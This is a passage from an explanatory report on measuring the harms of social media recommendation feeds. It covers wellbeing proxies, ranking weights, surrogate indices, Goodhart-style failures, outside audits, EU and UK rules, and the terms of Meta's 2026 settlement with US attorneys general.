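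Cunningham and colleagues caution against reading null results as proof that platforms have no effect on broad outcomes. But an inconclusive result isn't evidence of an effect either, and someone who attributes every null result to the sample size is no longer testing the claim that platforms cause harm. If a well-designed trial reduced weight-loss videos for people with eating disorders and the estimated effect fell within a narrow range around zero, the reasonable conclusion would be that these videos matter less than many people feared.

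### Is wellbeing too political to measure?

Docherty and Biega object to efforts to measure users' wellbeing. They distinguish three ideas of wellbeing. The hedonic view defines it as feeling good and being satisfied. The eudaimonic view defines it as functioning well and fulfilling one's capacities, and they cite a review that found 45 versions of this idea and 63 measures of it. Structural accounts tie wellbeing to circumstances such as income, housing, race and access to health care. A company that chooses one questionnaire is also choosing one of these ideas, usually without telling its users.

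Critics argue that subjective wellbeing, the usual measure, reflects a Western and individualistic view of the person. In cultures that value duty and social harmony more, someone might be living well by local standards and still report little pleasure. A global platform that optimises for one wellbeing scale would spread the values behind it.

Their political argument is that measuring individual feelings makes distress look like a personal problem. If someone spends her nights online because she is poor, isolated or facing discrimination, a better feed does little about the cause. They add that treating her unhappiness as a matter of healthy or unhealthy app use suits the companies, because it shifts responsibility to users and leaves the business model unchanged. They suggest involving communities in designing measures, stating openly what a product's makers mean by living well, and sometimes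 deciding not to build the product.

Much of this is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out measurement. A randomised experiment can measure the feed's effect even if the feed isn't the main cause of anyone's unhappiness, because poverty and discrimination affect the treatment and control groups alike. A person with a chronic illness may score low on feeling "active and vigorous" whatever she watches, but she is equally likely to be in either group. The cultural objection is much stronger against comparing average scores between countries, where people may understand the questions differently.

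A platform also doesn't need a full theory of the good life to prevent a specific harm. The narrower the outcome it targets, the less it has to assume about how its users should live. People who disagree about pleasure, duty and achievement can agree that an eating disorder is bad for the person who has it. Docherty and Biega themselves discuss harm reduction as an alternative to invasive monitoring, and give the example of limiting exposure to violent videos.

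Even a narrow outcome requires someone to decide which injuries to count and whose answers to report separately. A platform that publishes only an average for all users could overlook harm concentrated among poor teenagers or in one country. Platforms should ask the people most at risk which outcomes matter to them, test the translated questions with speakers of each language, and publish results by group where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy. If a trial finds that re-ranking barely changes wellbeing, the feed may be only a small part of the problem, and better housing or mental health care would then help those users more than another ranking term.

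## Putting a proxy into the ranking and catching its failures

Once a platform has chosen a proxy, it has to decide how much the proxy should influence the feed. The platform can give it a weight in the value function, set a hard limit, check the proxy before each launch, or make it a goal for the year. Most platforms will need more than one of these methods, because they fail in different ways.

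### Weights and hard limits

Suppose a platform predicts both engagement and the answer to a survey question, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Item A, a before-and-after clip, scores 0.6 on engagement and 0.2 on the predicted answer. Item B, a cooking lesson, scores 0.4 and 0.7. If *w* is the weight on the survey answer, the totals are:

$$s(A) = 0.6 + 0.2w, \qquad s(B) = 0.4 + 0.7w$$

| Survey weight | Item A | Item B |
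|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The two items tie at a weight of 0.4, and B ranks first at any higher weight. The weight sets how much engagement the platform will give up for a better survey answer, but high enough predicted engagement can always outweigh a worse answer. For example, if A's predicted engagement rose to 0.8, A would lead again by 0.92 to 0.82, even at a weight of 0.6.

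A hard limit excludes a video however engaging it is. If the platform never recommends videos with a predicted answer below 0.3, item A disappears. But this limit removes a video at 0.29 and keeps one at 0.31, and predictions that correlate at only 0.2 with people's real answers are too inaccurate to separate the two. A weight is better for a weak prediction because an error usually moves a video only a few places, while a limit is better for a label that reviewers can apply reliably, such as instructions for extreme dieting.

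The platform can also set the limit on the whole feed. Suppose the predicted answer must average at least 0.5, and every video resembles either A or B. At least 60% of the feed must then resemble B, because 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. If creators make their clips more engaging and A's engagement score rises to 0.7, a fixed survey weight of 0.5 no longer keeps B ahead (A scores 0.80 and B 0.75). The limit still keeps at least 60% of the feed for videos like B. However, the average engagement the platform gives up rises from 0.12 to 0.18 without anyone deciding that it should.

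YouTube describes a rule of this kind for misinformation. A viewer may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company demotes "borderline" videos anyway. It aims to keep views of them that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. This target depends on the classifier that identifies borderline videos, because any it misses don't count towards the 0.5%.

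Limits alone aren't enough, because the system still has to rank whatever remains. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that must not promote false information. That rule doesn't determine which true stories to select.

Choosing the weight is also difficult. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise even long-term retention. Experiments need to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Ordinary usage records give more precise estimates, but differences between users bias those estimates. A weight that looks large may also have little effect on the feed. If nearly all predicted answers lie between 0.80 and 0.85, a weight of 0.4 will rarely change the gap between two videos' scores by more than 0.02.

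### Launch checks and yearly goals

A launch check blocks any change that makes the proxy worse but otherwise lets engineers try anything in the ranking. But a check that stops only statistically significant damage lets through any harm too small for the test to detect, and small harms add up. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Suppose 20 of the resulting launches each lower body satisfaction by 0.003 SD. No ordinary test would detect any of them, but together they lower it by 0.06 SD. Comparing users who received all 20 changes with a holdout group that received none could reveal the damage, with about 4,400 survey respondents in each group.

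A yearly goal measured against such a holdout covers all of a team's work and lets the team choose its methods. It also changes employees' incentives. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. They want platforms to publish the measures used to judge these teams and to continuously run holdouts that last at least 12 months.

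A goal needs a settled definition before anyone pursues it, because a team that can adjust the definition during the year may find that easier than improving the feed. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that YouTube had introduced the measure while still working out what "quality" meant.

### Linking a fast signal to a slow outcome

A team that waits a year for every result will learn very slowly. The usual shortcut is a surrogate measure, a quick result that predicts a slow one. Medical researchers use one when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several quick results into one prediction:

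1. Find records that contain both the quick results and the slow outcome for the same people, who need not have taken part in any experiment.
2. Estimate how strongly each quick result predicts the slow outcome.
3. Run a short experiment and measure how the change affects each quick result.
4. Multiply each effect by the strength of its prediction, and add up the products.

In the simplest case the estimate is:

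$$\text{long-term effect} \approx \sum_k \beta_k \, \Delta_k$$

Here *Δ<sub>k</sub>* is the effect of the change on quick result *k*, and *β<sub>k</sub>* is the difference in the slow outcome associated with a one-unit difference in that result. Suppose a platform wants to know how demoting before-and-after clips affects wellbeing after six months. In its records, people with body satisfaction 1 SD higher at two weeks have wellbeing 0.3 SD higher at six months, and people with 1 SD more late-night use have wellbeing 0.1 SD lower. A two-week experiment raises body satisfaction by 0.05 SD and cuts late-night use by 0.02 SD. The predicted gain in wellbeing at six months is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.017 SD.

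The prediction is valid only under three assumptions. The experiment must assign people at random, or as good as at random after the analysis adjusts for their prior differences. The link between the quick results and the slow outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the records. The change must affect the slow outcome only through the quick results. This last assumption, called surrogacy, is usually the hardest to defend. Suppose demoting the clips also hides some recovery posts, and the loss of support lowers wellbeing by 0.03 SD without affecting body satisfaction or late-night use. The true effect is then 0.017 − 0.03 = −0.013 SD, and the platform would launch a harmful change because it predicted a gain.

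Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. It can also happen when a hidden factor influences both results. Teenagers with supportive families may like their bodies more in March and be happier in September, even if body satisfaction contributes little to happiness. The 0.3 in the example would then be too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this mistake makes changes look better than they are, and could lead a platform to raise short-term engagement while lowering retention.

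The platform can't detect a failure of surrogacy from the procedure's two datasets, because neither shows both who got the change and how those people fared in the long run. Only a long experiment shows both, so Athey and colleagues checked their method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They predicted the long-term effects at one site, Riverside, from its first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits. They used three other sites to learn how such data related to later employment. The predictions came close to the real long-term effects. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests.

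*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for Netflix's own purposes, using 14 days of data to predict results at 63 days. This is the analysis that found 95% agreement, but that figure makes the prediction look better than it was. About 79% of the 63-day results weren't statistically significant, so a rule that never found an effect would also have agreed most of the time. The share of correct launches is more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% also deserved a launch at 63 days, and they made up 65% of all the changes that did. None of the changes it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

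These are good results, but the early signal was a two-week reading of the same measure the company cared about in the long run. A platform that uses clicks to predict mental health is predicting something much less like its early signal. Sigerson and colleagues' participants distrusted surrogates based only on usage records. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where many methods using such records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign.

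They preferred to learn the link from past experiments, as Netflix did for a later measure. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company compared a new proxy with the old one on 123 earlier tests, chosen because they resembled the tests the proxy would be used for. Few platforms have enough long experiments to do this, since an index needs at least as many long experiments as it has components. A link learned from notification experiments also may not apply to ranking. A platform could start with one or two long experiments in which it demotes weight-loss content and surveys people about their health.

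A proxy can also be accurate for most users but fail for a few. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method for scoring an existing proxy's reliability and finding the groups of users for whom it fails. For a weight-loss feed, an obvious group to check is volunteers with a history of eating disorders, because it may be a bad sign if they say they are satisfied.

### Two tests that changed direction

Short tests of quality terms are among the most likely to give misleading results, as happened in two tests mentioned earlier. Facebook users whose ranking had fewer quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. YouTube itself reported an eventual gain of 0.5% over two and a half months, probably in the same test.

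This is likely because people are slow to learn what to expect from a service. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft's Bing gave people less relevant search results. At first, users worked harder to finish the same task, which could be mistaken for higher engagement. They then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The effect also reversed over time when Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but more than the control group after a year.

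These cases are easy to overrate. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that public reports exaggerate how often results reverse, because reversals make better stories. Activity also doesn't measure health, and the Facebook users who became less active may have been no worse off. Still, the tests show that a team shouldn't reject a quality term just because activity dips in the first few weeks.

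These results also leave it unclear how long a test should run. YouTube's result reversed within three months, while Facebook's reversed between one month and two years. The 12-month holdout that Moehring and colleagues recommend might have been too short to detect Facebook's reversal.

### Selecting for the proxy's errors

One of Sigerson and colleagues' participants gave a simple example of Goodhart's law. A platform notices that engagement on day 7 of an experiment predicts engagement on day 60, so a team sends everybody a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60. The law also covers several other failures, which need different checks.

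The simplest failure can happen without anyone behaving badly. A ranking system selects the videos with the highest predictions, and a prediction can be high because the video is good or because the model is wrong. Suppose a model predicts survey answers for 1,000 candidate videos. It is right about 990 of them, and none of those predictions is above 0.8. The other ten are extreme fasting clips, a subject with few survey answers in the training data. The model predicts 0.9 for these clips, but viewers would give them 0.2. A feed of the ten videos with the highest predictions would contain only the fasting clips, even though the model is right about 99% of the candidates.

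The warning sign is that predicted survey answers rise after a launch while new answers don't. YouTube keeps some survey responses out of its model's training to see how closely the predictions match them. This is a sound check if it uses new answers about the videos that the new ranking puts at the top. In the example, the average overestimate is 0.7 among the videos people see but only 0.007 across all candidates.

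The same thing happens when a company chooses among experiments. If it tests 100 useless changes at the usual 5% significance level, two or three will appear to help by chance. A team that launches these and adds up their measured gains will report progress that never happened. One remedy is to randomly split each experiment's users in half, choose the winners using one half and measure the gain in the other.

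### Creators who adapt

Creators learn which posts the ranking rewards, even if nobody tells them. In a 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg described a "natural pattern" in which people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Moehring and colleagues dispute that the pattern is natural, because a system that rewards engagement encourages creators to make such content. Both explanations could be partly right. People may stop to look at something shocking in any feed, but the ranking determines whether creators benefit from posting it.

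Ranking by a health proxy would give accounts a reason to post whatever scores well on it. If recovery diaries scored well, some accounts would copy other people's diaries, and others would add a few words about recovery to ordinary diet clips. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2019 Facebook found foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, running a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups about ethnic or religious identity. Their main tactic was to repost content that had already attracted high engagement elsewhere.

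Early signs of adaptation include more views of copied posts, many new accounts using the same phrases, and a score that keeps rising while human reviewers see no improvement. Reviewers can confirm the problem by labelling a fresh random sample of what people watch. To measure the effect of creators' responses, a platform could introduce the new ranking in some countries and not others. Creators with mostly local audiences would then have a reason to adapt, which they don't have when a test covers 1% of viewers. But a comparison of 20 countries is much less precise than one of 20 million people.

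### Users who act strategically

Users also adapt to the ranking system. Someone who expects her likes to bring her more swimming videos may like every one she sees, including the dull ones. Some people also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey in which 32 of 100 people said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other users' feeds.

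This behaviour isn't always harmful. Fedorova and colleagues modelled a recommender that learns tastes from an incomplete table of who liked what and keeps only the strongest patterns. It can miss a small group's tastes and recommend popular items that the group's members don't much want. If enough other users deliberately like one of the group's niche items, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to detect, and the group gets better recommendations without making anyone else's worse. If those users overdo it, the system mistakes them for members of the group.

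They also tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads, with a small language model as the recommender. They simulated 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular young-adult books adding one of ten niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns, however, could recruit such a large share of readers.

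A campaign could promote either recovery diaries or pro-anorexia clips in this way, and no one could infer its motive from the likes. Fedorova and colleagues found that successful campaigns also raise engagement, so a company that profits from engagement has little reason to investigate them.

A platform should look for sudden bursts of the same action from connected accounts, and for likes that stop predicting survey answers. The best check is to survey randomly chosen viewers of the videos that received the burst. If people who volunteer their opinions praise a video that the randomly chosen viewers dislike, the platform should reduce the weight on likes for that video. A recovery campaign would pass this test if the surveyed viewers welcomed its posts.

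### Changing people until they answer well

A system can raise survey scores by showing people videos they like, or by changing what they like. Researchers call the second an induced preference shift. In the earlier model of changing tastes, a viewer started at 0.2 on a scale from ordinary cooking to extreme dieting, and drifted to about 0.51 after a steady supply of diet videos at 0.6. If she rates each video as 1 minus its distance from her current taste, her rating of the diet videos rises from 0.6 to about 0.91. The platform records an improvement of about half, though by her original taste she would still rate them 0.6.

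This can happen without anyone intending it. A system that learns which series of recommendations leads to high ratings next month may learn to change some people, because that raises their ratings more easily than pleasing them does. Training a system to predict only the next answer rewards steering less, but the system can still steer people by accident.

Feeds can change people's tastes, so it is also hard to decide whether a person's earlier or later tastes should count. Someone who has come to love swimming through her feed would be glad it showed her more than her earlier interests. But if only her later tastes count, a platform that manipulates her into liking what it recommends will appear to have served her well. One compromise is to ask people whether they approve of how their interests have changed. For diet content, health is a better standard, because an eating disorder harms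 the viewer even if she now prefers the videos that worsened it.

Mood causes a similar problem over minutes instead of months. If a system learns that people give higher ratings after a funny clip, it can raise its score by placing funny clips before surveys, without improving the videos the surveys ask about.

Ratings that rise in the app but not in a survey the next morning are a warning sign of either problem. To test for changed tastes, a platform can show the same set of mild videos to random samples of users with the new ranking and in a holdout. If users with the new ranking rate the old diet clips in that set higher than holdout users do, the feed has probably changed their tastes. To prevent the mood problem, the platform should choose survey moments at random and give the ranking system no information about when a survey is coming.

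### Unhappy users who leave

An average satisfaction score can rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 80 users score 7 and 20 score 3, so the mean is (80 × 7 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 6.2. If ten of the unhappy users leave and the other scores stay the same, the mean rises to (80 × 7 + 10 × 3) / 90 ≈ 6.6.

| What happens | Users counted | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 6.2 |
| Ten unhappy users leave | 90 | about 6.6 |
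| Ten unhappy users become satisfied and score 7 | 100 | 6.6 |

When the ten leave, the mean rises to 590 / 90, or about 6.6, although nobody is better off. A platform that helped ten unhappy users would report almost the same figure. Anyone who sees only the two means can't tell whether a platform helped its unhappy users or drove them away.

The first clue is a drop in the number of respondents, especially if the missing ones gave low scores last time. The remedy is to fix the list of users at the start and survey all of them at the end, emailing those who have left. If none of the ten replies, the platform can still calculate the possible range of the mean for the original 100. On a scale from 0 to 10, that range is from 5.9 (if all ten would answer 0) to 6.9 (if all ten would answer 10). Because it includes 6.2, the platform can't claim an improvement.

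Leaving may even have been good for the ten, as the deactivation experiments suggest, but only a survey that reaches them could show it. Sigerson and colleagues point out a related problem with short experiments, which include too many heavy users and may completely miss people who don't open the app during the test. Someone who quit last year because diet videos upset her is in neither the treatment group nor the control group, so the test can't show that a better ranking might have kept her.

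### Pairing each proxy with a companion measure

A proxy can't reveal all of its own errors, so each one needs a second measure that fails for different reasons. Watch time is better paired with a survey the next morning than with comments. An infuriating video can raise both watch time and comments, but a viewer who stayed up too late watching can report that in the survey.

| Proxy | Best use | Main risk | Companion measure |
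|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Low weight in the value function | Clickbait | Survey answers from people who watched |
| Watch time | Weight, for choosing between similar low-risk videos | Content that people find hard to stop watching | Time people say they wanted to spend |
| Comments and shares | Weight on friends' posts, none on health posts | Creators who provoke arguments | Random surveys of people who read the posts |
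| Total time | Interpreting other results in launch checks | Treating every minute alike | Visits and session length, separately |
| Retention | Long-run goal | Habit, or an illness that keeps people returning | Health surveys that include people who left |
| Compulsive use | Holdout comparison | A fall because unhappy users have left | Number of users leaving, and a survey of them |
| Quality score | Weight, or a hard limit where labels are reliable | Classifier errors and evasion by creators | Human labels on a fresh random sample |
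| Item-level survey | Weight in the value function | Satisfied viewers who are unwell, and changed tastes | Health surveys, and ratings of a fixed set of videos |
| User control | Limit on what that user sees | Few people use it, and groups can misuse it | Random surveys about the same videos |
| Exposure to labelled content | Cap for each person, and a yearly goal | A low average that hides heavy exposure | Exposure of the top 5%, with human labels |
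| Reported bad experiences | Holdout comparison, and a yearly goal | Harm that people don't recognise | Exposure records and symptom scales |
| Wellbeing and symptom scales | Long holdouts, and trials with vulnerable volunteers | Too few answers to detect a small effect | Narrow questions, such as body satisfaction |
| Wellbeing inferred from behaviour | Group averages among volunteers | A ranking change that makes the model inaccurate | New survey answers from both groups |

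## Judging a platform's claim to have reduced harm

Most of the checks described so far need data that only the platform has. A regulator, auditor or outside researcher usually starts with much less, perhaps a press release in which the company claims that teenagers now see far fewer harmful weight-loss videos. They have to find out what the company measured, test what they can without its help, and know which laws they can use to make it disclose the rest.

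### What to ask the company for

| Request | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of harmful content, with every revision and its date | A narrower definition lowers the count | The definition changed during the period in the claim |
| Label error rates, by language, from fresh random samples that people labelled | A classifier that misses more finds less | The company reports only overall "accuracy" |
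| Exposure by age and group, including the most exposed 5% and 1% | An average can fall while the heaviest exposure rises | The only figure is prevalence |
| Ranking weights and limits for this content, with dates | They show whether the policy affects the feed | The weights come without the usual range of the predictions they multiply |
| Holdout results, with the group's size, the length of the test and every outcome measured | A holdout separates the policy's effect from everything else that changed | The company compares only "before" with "after" |
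| Survey wording and response rates | Both affect the answers | Either one changed between surveys |

If the claim is about a safety tool, the outsider should also ask how many people use it. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared what Meta and TikTok told EU regulators with internal documents from US lawsuits. It found that very few minors had adopted the screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls that the companies listed as safeguards, with adoption below 2% for many of these tools. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports testimony that 0.165% of teenagers turned on an Instagram feature that prompted them to take breaks. Even if the feature improved each of those teenagers' wellbeing by 0.5 SD, the average for all teenagers would rise by less than 0.001 SD.

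A platform's criteria for launching new tools are also useful evidence. According to Chapman and Steinberg, TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. A tool that meets that requirement can't do much about excessive use. Plaintiffs choose which documents to file, so lawsuits give a selective record, but a regulator can ask for the full set of launch criteria.

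Companies sometimes dispute their own surveys. In a deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026), Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". A spokesman pointed out that the 19% figure came from users' accounts of their experiences, not from a review of posts. The distinction is fair, but a company that dismisses embarrassing self-reports can't cite better ones as evidence that harm has fallen. Outsiders should ask every year for both survey results and figures from reviews of posts.

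### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

The recommendations in *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, would make much of this information public. Besides the 12-month holdouts and the measures used to judge product teams, the report calls on platforms to disclose the data and weights behind their recommendations and how they measure long-term value to users. It also recommends that platforms submit to independent audits, make minors' feeds serve long-term value by default, and publish combined holdout results, which would be the most useful of the proposed disclosures.

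The institute later helped write *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a guide for courts based on nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders, including those on tobacco and opioids. The guide recommends surveys that follow users over time, which the company would pay for but not control. It also recommends a public archive of company documents, a research fund, and legal protection for researchers who collect public or donated data. It favors compulsory measurement because companies are cutting internal research now that plaintiffs use it against them, which leaves less to disclose voluntarily.

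In the proposed "universal" holdouts, a group of users would miss every design change for at least a year. The drawback for children is that the group would also miss new safeguards, as happened in TikTok's experiment on clusters of harmful content. If a platform gave the safeguards to everyone, the holdout couldn't measure their effects. A reasonable compromise is to withhold a new safeguard from minors only when there is real doubt that it works, for a short time, and with a limit on each account's exposure.

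### What outsiders can test on their own

A researcher can set up test accounts without anyone's permission, although most platforms' terms forbid fake ones. A test of a weight-loss feed might work like this:

1. Create two groups of new accounts with a stated age of 15.
2. Make one group watch every weight-loss video to the end and skip everything else. Make the other group watch videos at random.
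3. Record what each account receives for two weeks, and have people label the videos without knowing which account received them.
4. Compare the share of weight-loss videos in the two groups, and repeat the test after the company announces an improvement.

The sample size is the number of accounts, not the number of videos. If the share varies between identical accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a test with 20 accounts per group can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 390 accounts per group.

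Test accounts show how the system responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, but not how many teenagers behave that way. These accounts also can't show how the content affects health, because they don't represent real users, and a company that recognises them could treat them differently.

Data donation shows what real people saw. Users download their own records, as EU law entitles them to, and pass them to researchers. The records often list what someone watched but not everything the app offered. Researchers also can't label a video that has since disappeared, so they may miss some of the worst content. Donors are volunteers, and few of them have extreme exposure, since the most exposed 5% of a sample of 500 is only 25 people.

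A browser extension can record and change a feed, so researchers can run randomised experiments without the company's cooperation. But recruiting participants is expensive, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found, and its extension didn't work on phones, where most teenagers watch short videos.

Of these methods, only independent surveys, such as the Neely Center's, record how people say they are doing, but they can't show what caused the answers. Combining methods helps. For example, researchers could ask data donors about body satisfaction every month and compare each person's answers after heavier and lighter exposure, though the result would still be only a correlation.

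### What three regimes make a platform measure

| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act | Meta's US settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform must assess | Systemic risks, including serious harm to health | The risk to children from each kind of harmful content | How often teenagers see inappropriate content or have harmful experiences |
| Numerical standard | None for exposure or health | None for feeds | Errors in age checks, and response times to reports |
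| Outside check | Yearly audit, the European Commission and approved researchers | Ofcom | An auditor and a committee of attorneys general |
| The public sees | Edited assessments and audit reports | Ofcom's own research | Summaries of the auditor's findings |

The EU regime is the only one of the three that explicitly makes a platform assess effects on health, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the platform hires and pays. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, so it can approve safeguards that are thoroughly described but don't work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that neither TikTok's assessment nor its audit considered whether its time-management tools worked. Chapman and Steinberg found a similar gap in the first two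 years of assessments, even though the companies had the necessary data. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concluded that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency in their current form.

Article 40 may prove more useful. It gives researchers access to public data and, since October 2025, has let researchers approved by a national regulator apply for internal data to study systemic risks. A good first request would be for data on how exposure to weight-loss content is distributed among minors, with and without TikTok's dispersion. But the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok restricted researchers' access even to public data, according to Particle News' *EU accuses TikTok and Meta of breaching Digital Services Act transparency rules*.

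Under Ofcom's children's codes, in force since July 2025, services with risky recommender systems should keep content that is *likely* to be in the strictest class, such as pro-eating-disorder videos, out of children's feeds. They should also give less prominence to content that is likely to be in the other classes, including body stigma content. Because the content only has to be "likely" to belong to a class, a platform can act on the output of an imperfect classifier before a reviewer has decided.

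Ofcom doesn't set a maximum for how much harmful content may get past a platform's filters, or for how many recovery diaries they may remove by mistake. A service can therefore follow the code and still have a poor classifier. Ofcom has to discover this itself, by demanding internal data or asking children what they have seen. EconoTimes reported that in 2026 Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content. Exposure might have risen without the filters, so this doesn't prove they failed, but nobody can yet show a national improvement.

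### Meta's settlement with the attorneys general

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. They had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook in ways that drive compulsive use by young people. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge approved the agreement the next day. The terms below come from EFF (2026), a digital rights group that quotes the agreement at length, and *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

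| Area | Default for under-18s |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, not counting messages or videos of at least 22 minutes |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 am, except to messages |
| Notifications | Most are off from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours |
| Prompts | After every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Appearance | No like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
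| Feed | Personalised as before, with the option of a chronological one |
| Reports of harmful content | Meta must respond to 90% within six hours |

The Meta settlement limits teenagers' time, and only a parent can lift the limits, but it leaves the ranking of the default feed largely alone. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute considers this the central omission (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). Meta only has to remind teenagers every 90 days that they can switch to the chronological feed, and few people change a default. A girl whose feed is full of weight-loss videos will see fewer of them because she has less time, but they may make up as large a share of her feed as before.

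Under their settlement, the attorneys general and Meta must agree on an independent auditor, who can examine raw data, internal documents, systems and staff, except legally privileged material. The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Bansal and Hendrix report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that Meta must produce a plan to correct any "material weakness", but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told them that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), so outside researchers won't be able to recalculate any result.

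The settlement clauses that EFF quotes don't require Meta to measure teenagers' health. Meta must regularly evaluate how often teenagers see "Age Inappropriate Content" and have "Harmful Experiences". The agreement defines inappropriate content largely by Meta's own rules, so a flattering before-and-after clip probably won't count. Cooper found no duty to measure harm itself, but also nothing that rules out measuring it. The committee and the auditor were due to agree on a work plan about 90 days after the settlement. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* notes that the auditor will set or approve the measures. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the auditor and the states will assess both whether Meta has made the changes and whether they work. Whether anyone asks teenagers about their sleep or body image therefore depends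 on the work plan.

Platformer reports that Meta has also promised an independent foundation that would give researchers data from consenting users. Cooper couldn't find this commitment in the settlement, so the states may have no way to enforce it.

The agreement is much stricter about age checks. Within two years, Meta's own methods may misclassify no more than 5% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. Up to 50,000 of every million 13- to 15-year-olds could still lose their protections, not counting those who deliberately fool the check. EFF found no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers. A similar cap on missed eating disorder videos would better show whether feeds had become safer.

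Surveys already measure teenagers' sleep, so researchers could test without Meta's help whether the night block improves it, as it plausibly should. Florida didn't join the settlement, so if Meta leaves its settings there unchanged, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep changes in Florida and elsewhere. However, one state is a weak comparison group, and teenagers may move to TikTok at midnight. Hiding like counts is unlikely to have a measurable effect on general wellbeing, because Instagram's own test found none.

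PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* totals the agreement's payments at $12.19 billion guaranteed and $17.21 billion at most. Meta's announcement gives a total of about $18 billion. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the roughly $5 billion that isn't guaranteed depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and paying comparable sums. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) names only YouTube and TikTok. If the rivals join, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block lengthens to nine hours. If they don't, the time limits end after five years, though most other duties last ten.

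Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app will open another. This is plausible, and a common standard would reduce the problem. But the arrangement rewards states for spreading the restrictions to other companies, not for showing that the restrictions help anyone.

EFF objects, on privacy and speech grounds, to the age check that everyone has to go through and to the states' new power to contest how Meta applies its content rules, which have sometimes blocked posts about abortion medication or breast cancer. The child advocacy group Fairplay called the night block the most significant change yet required of Meta, but was disappointed that recommendations stay on by default. Matthew Lawrence, a lawyer on Hendrix's panel, fears that the companies will come to control their own regulation, because a committee of six offices lacks the staff to question an auditor's plan.

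The best defence of the settlement is that the states might otherwise have got nothing. Lawrence himself pointed out that Meta could have appealed to the Supreme Court and won outright. Another panellist, Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thought the states had obtained more than a legislature could have, given the constitutional protection of speech. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, adds that compromises rarely satisfy advocacy groups. These are good reasons to settle, but they don't make the settlement evidence that harm has fallen.

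### The New Mexico order

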